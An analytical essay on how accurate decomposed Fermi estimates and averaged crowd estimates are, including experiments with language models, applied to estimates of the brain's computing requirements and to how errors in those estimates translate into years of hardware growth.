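Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, expected splitting to improve accuracy partly because errors in the parts "should tend to compensate for one another". They tested 151 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, on up to five questions. About half the students guessed each quantity directly. The others estimated parts that two of the authors and another professor had chosen without knowing the answers. For the number of packs of Polaroid color film used in the United States in 1970, the parts were the population, family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs used per owner and the share of film that was color.

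The researchers scored each answer by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. An error ratio of 100 is a log error of +2 or −2. The median error ratio was smaller with splitting in 11 of 13 comparisons, the same in one and slightly larger in one. For the pounds of tobacco produced in 1969, 64% of direct guesses were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates. Splitting made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families, which students could already guess to within a factor of 1.4. These figures are rough because each comparison had only about 25 students on each side. For example, the median error ratio of the direct guesses about tobacco was 103 in one group of students, 18 in another and 9 in a third.

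The hardest question was about a radio contest in which Philadelphia high schools competed to send in the most handwritten postcards. Splitting the estimate reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, so the typical student was still wrong by a factor of more than 100. Two of the parts were the share of students who took part in the contest and the number of cards each one wrote, and the people answering had little information about either. The right answer was 66.5 million cards. The journal misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated that figure without anyone noticing that it was 1,000 times too high.

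That story comes from *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994), which also reanalyzed an experiment with 45 people and 16 problems from *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988). Six of the problems had answers of more than seven digits, and people's guesses varied widely. Splitting these estimates into parts cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. Splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five problems with smaller answers and closer agreement among guesses.

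The figure of 99.3 is the error of the group's geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Averaging removes much of the random error in individual estimates, so a group average that is wrong by a factor of about 100 suggests that most people were wrong in the same direction.

### How large and uncertain the quantity is

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a larger experiment to find out when splitting helps. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or split versions of ten problems. The correct answers to four problems had at most four digits, and those to the other six had at least seven. The table gives the average error ratios (geometric means). The last column is the direct error divided by the split error, so a value above 1 means that splitting helped.

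| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct error | Split error | Direct ÷ split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
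| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and pants were small enough that they could be due to chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as "approximately a 20-fold improvement", but they got this by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives an average improvement by a factor of about 4.7 for the six large quantities. For the four small ones, splitting about doubled the error. The error of 1.86 for car accidents also looks too low, because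 the paper's own figures for the spread of the answers imply an average error of at least 2.7.

MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that splitting is worth trying when the quantity is very large and very uncertain, and when people can estimate the parts better than the whole. The wheat question met these conditions, but the question about the number of Argentine immigrants did not, because people's estimates of each part varied as much as their direct guesses. The middle half of the estimates spanned one order of magnitude in each case, and the middle half of the products spanned 2.14 orders. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend testing both methods on about 20 people before splitting an important question, and using direct guesses if those vary less than the products.

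Their data also suggest that the largest gains had little to do with random errors canceling. Three quarters of the direct guesses for car accidents were below about 1.5 million, although the true figure was 24.1 million. Splitting raised the estimates toward the true figure, even though the split estimates varied more than the direct guesses. In eight of the ten problems, splitting raised both the lower and the upper quartile. The upward shift helped where direct guesses were far too low. For the immigrants, where most direct guesses were already too high, it made the error much worse, and for shoes and wheat at least three quarters of the split estimates were too high.

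### Experiments that found little or no gain

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and Conquer*, found the same reversal and no overall gain. They asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each of several almanac quantities. Some people did this for the quantity itself, some for parts the researchers specified, and some for parts they chose themselves. Neither kind of splitting significantly changed the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the ranges (whether they contain the truth as often as they should). Direct guesses tended to be too low, and many true values fell in the top 1% of people's distributions. Split estimates tended to be too high, and many true values fell in the bottom 1%.

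A poor choice of parts does not easily explain this result. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in that experiment said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. The researchers also gave them the US population, which had caused trouble in Oregon.

Calibration hardly improved in Oregon either. People who guessed directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% were. With splitting, the figures were 32.6% and 9.0%, so the gap narrowed only because people expected fewer of their answers to be that close.

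Some evidence from judgments of probability favors splitting. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through a related event and a series of conditional probabilities. The split answers were more accurate, and they were more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again. But a probability estimate can't be wrong by several orders of magnitude, as a guess about wheat can, unless the true probability is tiny.

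There is little research on splitting estimates. A forum post, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research by Lawrence and others, which found that only a few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. A commenter on the post points out that people asked to split a question also think about it for longer, so any gain might come from the extra effort. That could apply to the 1975 experiment, in which few of the students who guessed directly wrote down any calculations.

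In most of these experiments the researchers chose the parts. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 students who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. The students who made their own splits did worse on both problems, though the difference could be due to chance. In *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment* (1989), Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic found that training can teach people to build complete and useful splits, but that a wrong fact in one part can seriously bias the result.

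### Averaging the estimates of several people

Researchers who doubt a single estimate often average several. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) explain that averaging two estimates helps when one is too high and the other too low, which they call bracketing. The error of the average is then always smaller than the mean of the two estimates' errors.

Suppose the true value is 10^15 and two researchers estimate 10^14 and 10^17. Their log10 errors are −1 and +2, which average 1.5 in size, but the geometric mean of their estimates, 10^15.5, is off by only 0.5 because the estimates bracket the true value, with one below it and one above. If they had estimated 10^16 and 10^17, the geometric mean would be off by 1.5, the same as the average researcher. Larrick and Soll found that many people fail to see the benefit of bracketing and think an average is no more accurate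 than a typical judge.

Bracketing is less common when people know the same things. In Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals*, Soll says that bracketing requires people with different perspectives, information and training. Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that even a large, skilled crowd can produce a biased mean if its members share information.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested how seeing other people's answers affects estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accuracy. In groups of 12, the students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. Seeing other people's estimates made the students' answers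 converge and increased their confidence, but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group as a whole.

Averaging didn't fully cancel people's errors, even before they saw anyone else's answers. The geometric mean of the first estimates was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%. The ordinary mean was too high on all six, by 59% to 1,357%, because a few very large guesses raised it.

Discussion can still help if people exchange reasons as well as numbers. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) gave 16 questions to undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In two of the conditions, groups of eight to ten chatted online for 90 seconds about their estimates and reasons, then answered again. Their second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions.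 Students who answered again on their own didn't improve significantly on any. The discussions made the estimates less independent, but what people learned from one another improved accuracy more than the lost independence reduced it.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) may explain why such studies disagree. In its reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people in total, the effect of social influence depended on both how the first estimates were distributed and who influenced whom.

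### Language models on Fermi questions

Recent experiments put Fermi questions to language models, which can answer the same question hundreds of times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models that anyone can download. They separated the error that a model repeats each time it answers a question from the error that varies between attempts. In the median model, the repeated error made up about 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers on a logarithmic scale therefore reduced the typical model's error by only 1.7%. If the errors had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%. Letting copies of the same model see one another's answers and revise their own hardly helped either. In teams of five copies, the spread of the estimates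 fell by 93%, but the repeated error stayed about the same.

Different models also made similar mistakes. All 15 overestimated quantities below about 10^6 and underestimated larger ones. Their errors on individual questions were still strongly correlated (0.60 to 0.69) after allowing for that pattern. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but the combination was no better than the best of the five.

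Splitting a question made the results worse in one version of the experiment, in which the models listed factors and a program multiplied them without arithmetic mistakes. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the choice of factors, and point out that a product of several wrong factors can be further off than a single wrong guess. The ordinary version had already asked the models to reason explicitly, so the experiment doesn't strictly compare splitting with guessing. Giving each model a template for splitting the question seemed to reduce the error by 0.10 orders of magnitude, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

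Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, got better results from averaging. They asked people and models to guess quantities such as how many marbles fit in a cup, and taking the median of several guesses from a model was consistently more accurate than the other methods they tried. The two studies are compatible because a model's guesses about containers vary more from one attempt to the next, which leaves more random error for averaging to remove. When Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 15 container questions, one model's error fell by 21.7%, though the median model's fell by only 2.1%.

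Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. According to *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (2025), the competition gives full points for the right order of magnitude and a third fewer for an answer one order of magnitude off. When asked for ranges that should contain the answer 99% of the time, the models gave ranges that contained it about 65% of the time. Asking for 90% or 99.8% instead hardly changed that share.

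Epstein's group used small, cheap models, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off their models' extended reasoning. Neither group tested the strongest models of 2026, which may make much smaller errors.

### From test questions to the brain

A brain estimate easily meets one of MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions, because the answer has 14 digits or more even at the bottom of Carlsmith's range and nobody has a useful hunch about it. Multiplying parts is therefore probably better than guessing the total directly, as it was for wheat and car accidents, but it is unclear how much better. The split estimates for the six large quantities in Oregon still had a median error of about a factor of 8, even though their parts were things like population and yearly purchases, which people know from daily life.

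The condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the whole is harder to meet, because the number of operations needed per signal is still largely a guess. This makes a brain estimate more like the postcard contest, where one or two parts were almost as obscure as the answer, and the typical estimate was still off by a factor of more than 100 after splitting.

Unlike students guessing from memory, brain researchers can look up measurements, take months over the work and ask colleagues to check it. This should reduce their errors on anything that someone has measured. But experts who read the same papers can use the same wrong input, as many did with firing rates of around 100 per second, and then their estimates will all be too high or all too low.

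The experiments also used an agreed question and, usually, an agreed list of parts. Changing the question can affect an estimate more than any error in the parts. The blog post *Fermi Estimates* estimates the number of trained acrobats in the United States at 850,000 if the term covers anyone who has had substantial training, and at 1,000 to 3,000 if it covers only people who could work as professionals. Likewise, better guesses for the parts wouldn't settle whether Moravec or Bostrom is right about what a computer must reproduce.

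Most importantly, these experiments all compare estimates with known answers, and the brain has no known answer. Researchers can measure only how much their estimates differ from one another, and close agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of one model see one another's answers, the spread almost disappeared, but the copies were about as wrong as before. Epstein and colleagues corrected their models' ranges so that the 99% ranges contained the right answer close to 99% of the time, but only by using similar questions with known answers to work out how much wider the ranges should be. Nobody has a set of brains with known computing requirements, so researchers can't check in this way whether a range for the brain is wide enough.

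## Errors about which brain processes count

Nobody knows how much computing a brain needs, but Carlsmith tries the same kind of counting on a machine of known speed, the V100, an AI chip that performs about 10^14 operations per second. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, which is 200,000 times too high. The transistor count and clock speed are correct, but the assumption of one operation per transistor per tick is wrong because a single addition takes many transistors.

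Correcting the inputs to an estimate doesn't fix a wrong model. Recordings and energy use were enough to correct Bostrom's firing rate. But if a neuron's branches do their own computing, correcting the neuron count, synapse count or firing rate won't fix his estimate, because his calculation has no factor for branches. Carlsmith found that published estimates based on spikes at synapses run from about 10^12 to 10^17 and differ mainly in their synapse counts and firing rates. If spikes at synapses are the wrong thing to count, all of these estimates are wrong.

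Adding a process to a simulation increases the computing power it needs, and treating a group of neurons as one unit reduces it. Either change can be large. By Carlsmith's account, Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that about 10^16 signals cross the brain's synapses per second, then allowed 1,000 calculations for each one to cover interactions in the dendrites. That raised his upper bound to 10^19 without any new measurement. The neuroscientist Henry Markram has given 10^18 for a very detailed simulation of the brain and 4 × 10^29 for one that includes its molecules.

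### Enough, necessary or faithful

Some of the published figures differ because they answer different questions. Carlsmith (2020) illustrates this with a bridge in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study. If you want to build a brick bridge and the only existing one contains 100,000 bricks, that number is enough, but the minimum could be much lower. If the existing bridge is made of steel, it isn't even clear what it would mean for a number of bricks to be "equivalent" to it. A brain estimate can likewise be an amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain's abilities, the minimum needed to match them, or the amount needed for a faithful simulation, which copies the brain's parts as well as its abilities.

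In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle estimated the brain's computing power in three ways. Scaling up from the retina, as Moravec did, gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. Multiplying 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second gave 10^16, and a calculation from the brain's energy use gave 2 × 10^15. Merkle concluded that the brain's "raw computational power" is between 10^13 and 10^16.

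Eric Drexler compared AI systems for recognizing images, recognizing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work. He concluded in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), as quoted by AI Impacts, that machines performing 10^15 operations per second "exceed the basic functional capacity of the human brain".

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) instead estimates the computing power needed to copy a brain in software, with separate figures for different levels of detail. Participants in their workshop found three levels most plausible: a network of neurons exchanging spikes, the electrical state of each part of each neuron, and that electrical state plus the chemistry inside the cells. The full list of estimates, which Carlsmith summarizes, runs from 10^15 for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for the random behavior of single molecules.

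One of the highest estimates comes from a 2015 blog post by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers. He includes computation in the dendrites and calls his estimate a lower bound.

| Source | Operations per second | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | Additions that would produce the retina's output, scaled up to the brain | Enough, if the brain resembles the retina |
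| Merkle, overall | 10^13 to 10^16 | Events at synapses, nerve impulses and the retina's work | The brain's own capacity, in mixed units |
| Drexler | Below 10^15 | The work of AI systems on tasks that parts of the brain also do | Enough |
| Carlsmith, central range | 10^13 to 10^17 | Spikes at synapses, decisions to fire, and learning | Enough |
| Carlsmith, upper tail | Above 10^21, with a probability under 10% | Whatever the brain's tasks require | Minimum |
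| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | Neurons exchanging spikes | Faithful simulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrophysiology | 10^22 | Electrical states within each neuron | Faithful simulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolome | 10^25 | Chemistry within each neuron as well | Faithful simulation |
| Dettmers | 1.075 × 10^21 | Synapses, dendritic branches and recent time steps | Claimed lower bound on the brain's computing |

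Many of these figures are compatible. A machine with 10^15 operations per second might do everything a person can do, while a chemically detailed copy of that person's brain needs 10^25. But Dettmers and Carlsmith do disagree. Dettmers thinks it is naive to expect general intelligence from much less computing than the brain does, while Carlsmith thinks far less is probably enough.

Carlsmith's view still leaves a substantial chance of high requirements. If the chance that 10^15 is enough is only a little over one half, and the chance that more than 10^21 is required is under 10%, there could be a chance of 40% or more that the true minimum lies between those figures. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk probably leaned toward low figures. The participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop were probably a strongly selected group too, since people who attend a workshop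 on brain emulation are unlikely to be typical neuroscientists.

### How much detail a neuron needs

Carlsmith gives the most weight to modeling the brain's mechanisms. In this method, processes inside a cell can affect a person's abilities only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest. The computing power required then has three parts: ordinary signaling between neurons, learning, and all other kinds of signaling.

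Ordinary signaling includes both the effect of a spike at a synapse and the receiving neuron's "decision" whether to fire. Carlsmith compares several models of that decision, each applied to 10^11 neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Operations per second for one neuron | For the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, updated 100 times a second | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation model, updated 1,000 times a second | 13,000 | 10^15 |
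| Hodgkin–Huxley model of the cell's electrical channels, updated 10,000 times a second | 1.2 million | 10^17 |
| Seven-layer neural network trained to imitate a detailed model | 10^10 | 10^21 |
| The detailed model itself (a very rough figure) | 10^13 | 10^24 |

The rows differ by up to 11 orders of magnitude, although they all use the same number of neurons.

Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin–Huxley row more than enough, partly because simpler models have predicted the behavior of real neurons fairly well. In one review, simplified models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But the experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, so these tests left out whatever the dendrites do.

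The best evidence for a much higher figure is the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron would respond to random signals at its synapses. The network predicted the spikes very accurately and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage at the cell body. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, whose response depends on the local voltage, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough. The extra computation therefore comes from a specific mechanism in the dendrites that the simple models leave out.

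This doesn't show that a brain needs 10^21 operations per second. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one might do the same job. They also imitated another computer model instead of a living cell. And predicting a system can take far more computing than the system itself usefully does. As Carlsmith points out, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest a more direct test: teaching a single living neuron a task that a network like theirs can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figure.

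In the same experiment, the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. An estimate based only on the detailed model would therefore have overstated the computing needed to predict this neuron's behavior by about three orders of magnitude.

One argument for lower figures comes from the shape of dendrites. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Carlsmith's employer, suggested that dendrites mostly add up small groups of inputs and apply a simple transformation to each sum. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, an addition takes one operation and a transformation takes ten. Adding everything at the cell body and transforming the total takes 1,010 operations. If ten dendritic branches each add and transform 100 inputs, and the cell body then adds and transforms the ten results, the total is 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it can't have more branch points than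 inputs, so the number of operations can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

That limit holds only if the program updates every input at every time step. Carlsmith's lower figures count computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 synapses receives one spike a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond. A program that also has to update 100 branches every millisecond would then do at least 100 times as much work as one that handles only the spike. So the argument about trees leaves open whether dendrites add a factor of two or 1,000. There is also evidence that dendrites are very active, since in one set of recordings from live animals they spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

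Learning is another large uncertainty. A common way to train artificial neural networks, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error, roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Several experts thought a similar increase would account for learning in the brain, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike. But one of them, Konrad Kording, suggested that the brain might also adjust its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. These far outnumber synapses, so counting them would raise the estimate.

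Carlsmith expects the remaining kinds of signaling to add little, because most of them are slow, rare or spread over many cells. For example, a nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical messenger larger and slower than those at synapses. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons (textbooks used to say ten times as numerous), so if each takes no more computation to model than a neuron, they would at most double the total. The case for ignoring electrical synapses, where current passes directly between cells, is weaker. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but a program may have to update them every millisecond instead of once a second, which could make up for a thousandfold difference in number. Carlsmith relies mainly on the impression that neuroscientists don't treat them as central.

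All of these models could also be too detailed. About ten variables often seem enough to describe the joint activity of thousands of neurons, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain uses many of them to represent one thing. A computer's parts are reliable, so it might be able to represent the ten variables directly. Carlsmith says he would put this possibility first on a list for further research, and he finds the reasons for going below the central range more persuasive than those for going above it.

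### The calculation behind 10^21

Dettmers reaches a similar figure to the seven-layer network by a different route, multiplying these factors:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × 10,000 × 5 × 250 × 5 = 1.075 × 10^21

They are the number of neurons, the updates per second, the synapses per neuron, the recent time steps that matter at each synapse, the dendritic branches per neuron (50 dendrites with five branches each), and the recent time steps that matter at each branch.

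The inputs are mostly reasonable, but they shouldn't all be multiplied together. Multiplying 10,000 synapses by 250 branches counts an operation for every pair of synapse and branch, 2.5 million in all, although each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could instead do the work for each synapse, add up the results on each branch and pass the totals toward the cell body, which takes about 10,000 + 250 operations. The two factors of five have a similar problem, because a program can store each synapse's current state and update it once per time step instead of going back over every combination of past steps.

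Most synapses are also inactive most of the time. If each one receives a spike about once a second and the effects last for a tenth of a second, only about 1,000 of a neuron's 10,000 synapses need any work at a given step. The calculation then becomes:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (1,000 + 250) = 2.15 × 10^16

This estimate is 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's figure of 10^21, although both use the same numbers of neurons, synapses and branches. It allows only one operation for each active synapse or branch and nothing for learning, so it isn't a better estimate of what the brain needs. But the comparison shows that his figure depends on how the parts interact, not on how many there are.

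Dettmers has other reasons for thinking the true figure is high. The calculation leaves out signaling by proteins, changes in gene activity, glia and electrical synapses, among other things. Any of these could add to the total, though a process that matters in the brain may not take much computation to imitate. Dettmers also argues that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimized them heavily, so their complexity is unlikely to be wasted. Carlsmith lists constraints that could instead explain some of the complexity. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable cells that grow and maintain themselves, using instructions that fit in a genome, and it could never start again. An engineer with fast, reliable parts may not need the same solutions.

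Dettmers also attributes almost all of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that contains most of its neurons. This fits the evidence poorly. According to Carlsmith, the cerebellum has only about 10% of the brain's mass and uses less than 10% of its energy. Some people born without a cerebellum reportedly seem to have only mildly affected intelligence, if it is affected at all, although others have serious impairments. Energy use is an imperfect guide to computing, but it would be surprising if the cerebellum did nearly all of the brain's computing with so little of its energy.

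### Microtubules and the retina

The same issue came up much earlier, in the 1998 exchange among Hanson, Moravec and others. Paul Hughes objected that Moravec was treating neurons as simple on/off switches. Some people have suggested that microtubules, tiny protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, process information. If microtubules turned out to play a vital role, Hughes wrote, Moravec would have to raise his estimate "by at least 2 orders of magnitude".

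Moravec replied that he had estimated how much computing it takes to match what the retina does as a whole, rather than starting from neurons. If microtubules help the retina detect edges and motion, their contribution is already part of the result, so a program that gets the same result has replaced them too. He made one exception, for the case where the retina "provides results no one yet suspects".

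This answers Hughes's objection well for the retina, because an estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce the retina's behavior doesn't need an extra allowance for the mechanisms that produce it. But Moravec's exception turned out to be important, since researchers have found that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. His answer also doesn't fully justify scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. If some mechanism does much more in the cortex than in the retina, multiplying by volume will miss the difference. For example, the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, so scaling up from it could leave out much of the computation needed for learning.

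Counting microtubules can also change an estimate by far more than Hughes's factor of 100. In a 2006 calculation cited by Carlsmith, Jack Tuszynski counted the possible states of microtubule proteins and reached 10^21 operations per second, seven orders of magnitude above Moravec's figure.

There is little reason to accept such a large increase. Wlodzislaw Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence who joined the 1998 exchange, pointed out that all cells with a nucleus contain microtubules, including those of plants and brainless animals, and that the Hodgkin–Huxley model already describes neurons in a dish very well. Neither point rules out computing by microtubules in a living brain. But counting their possible states does not measure useful work, just as counting the V100's transistors did not.

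### Whether the four methods are independent

Carlsmith considers four methods, and several give overlapping ranges. The overlap is limited support for those ranges, because the methods rely on some of the same evidence.

The mechanistic method multiplies synapses, firing rates and operations per spike. The communication method appears to avoid this calculation by estimating how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts measures this in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark for how quickly a computer can follow links in a network, and puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Supercomputers typically perform about 1 trillion operations per second for every 1.9 billion TEPS, so AI Impacts concludes that a brain with the same ratio would perform about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

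But the TEPS range matches the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. According to Carlsmith, AI Impacts estimates 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The product is 0.18 × 10^14 for the two low figures and 6.4 × 10^14 for the two high ones. The communication method therefore differs from the mechanistic method only in its last step, where it uses about 530 operations per spike instead of 1 to 100. That ratio comes from eight supercomputers, and AI Impacts says it hasn't investigated whether brains have a similar one.

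The functional method is more independent, because it starts from a task. Its weakness is that it still uses neuron or synapse counts, or some other measure of size, to scale up from one part of the brain to the whole. Different authors' results may not be independent either. Merkle found his retina estimate "in good agreement" with Moravec's, but he cites Moravec's book and thanks him for comments. The estimates also agree despite different inputs. Merkle assumes that each fiber from the retina needs a new calculation 100 times a second and then scales up by a factor of 100 to 10,000, while Moravec assumes ten times a second and a factor of 100,000.

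Carlsmith also applies the functional method to vision in the cortex. An image-recognition network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 per second at the ten images a second that people can recognize. The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see, has about 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. If it did only what this network does, scaling up by neuron count would give only 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^12 operations per second for the whole brain.

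The visual cortex clearly does much more than the object-recognition network used to estimate its computing power. In one study of 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, the image in front of the animal explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. The network also recognizes far fewer kinds of object than a person does. Correcting for both problems requires guesses that could each raise the result by orders of magnitude, so an estimate from vision can end up close to the mechanistic range without supporting it much. Carlsmith treats such an estimate as weak evidence that the range isn't much too low.

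The limit method relies on physics, so it doesn't depend on synapses or firing rates. Sandberg derives a ceiling of about 10^22 operations per second from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. That ceiling is five orders of magnitude above the top of Carlsmith's central range, so it is consistent with almost any lower figure and is most useful for testing the highest estimates. If the ceiling holds, most of the operations in a simulation running at 10^25 per second must go to things that aren't part of the brain's computing.

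Merkle's energy calculation comes closer to an independent check. A nerve impulse uses energy because the cell must recharge its membrane after the impulse passes. From the membrane's voltage and capacity to store charge, Merkle calculated that an impulse uses about 5 × 10^−15 joules per millimeter. With about 10 watts available, all the brain's impulses together can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimeters per second. He guessed that an impulse passes about one synapse per millimeter, which gives 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. His estimate from the number of synapses and their firing rates was 10^16, so the two methods agree to within a factor of five.

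The methods' agreement is evidence of how many signals cross the brain's synapses, but it doesn't show how many operations each signal should count as. Merkle counts one operation per signal, Carlsmith allows up to 100 for its effect at the synapse, and Kurzweil's upper bound allows 1,000. The methods can therefore agree on the number of signals and still all be wrong about the amount of computing.

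Researchers could find out how much detail a brain simulation needs by building a complete working model of a small nervous system, then simplifying its neurons step by step until it no longer reproduced the animal's behavior. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. But in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of its behavior. A shortage of computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle.

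Until someone does this, it makes sense to keep the rival models separate instead of averaging them. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that simple neurons are enough, at 10^15 operations per second, and that every neuron needs something like the seven-layer network, at 10^21. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10^18, which would be wrong by a factor of 1,000 whichever model is right.

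## How many years a factor of 100 is worth

Kurzweil's and Moravec's figures of six or seven years for a factor of 100 follow from a short formula, which works only while computing power grows at a steady rate.

### From a factor to a delay

Suppose the best available machine performs C operations per second today, and this speed doubles every T years. After t years, the best machine performs C × 2^(t ÷ T) operations per second. If matching a brain takes N operations per second, computers catch up after

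t = T × log2(N ÷ C)

years, where log2, the base-2 logarithm, counts the doublings needed. If the true requirement is k times N, the wait grows by log2(k) doublings:

delay = T × log2(k)

A factor of 100 is 6.64 doublings, so if the estimate was 100 times too low, computers catch up later by 6.64 times the doubling time. If it was 100 times too high, they catch up sooner by the same number of years. The shift depends only on the factor and the doubling time, so it is the same whether the estimate was 10^14 or 10^17.

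| Growth in computing power | Doubling time | Years for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 5.2 months | 2.9 |
| Fourfold a year | 6 months | 3.3 |
| Twofold a year | 12 months | 6.6 |
| Tenfold every four years | 14 months | 8 |
| A hundredfold every ten years | 18 months | 10 |
| Twofold every two years | 24 months | 13 |
| Tenfold every 12 years | 43 months | 24 |

The number of years grows in proportion to the error's orders of magnitude. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, which is about 20 years of growth if computing power doubles every 18 months.

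### Which growth rate to use

An author can make a factor of 100 look small or large by choosing a different row of the table. Citing "Moore's law" does not determine which row to use, because the law has been stated in more than one way. Bostrom noted that Gordon Moore first described the density of circuits on a chip as doubling every year, and in 1975 predicted a doubling every two years. Bostrom preferred to state the law in terms of computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar.

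Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which the research institute updated in November 2026, gives current rates for several quantities. They differ so much that the same factor of 100 is worth three years for one question and more than eleven for another:

| Question | Relevant quantity | Recent growth | Years for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will a machine at a fixed price match a brain? | AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year | 11.5 |
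| How many brains could the AI chips sold each quarter match? | Computing power of new chips | 2.5 times a year | 5.0 |
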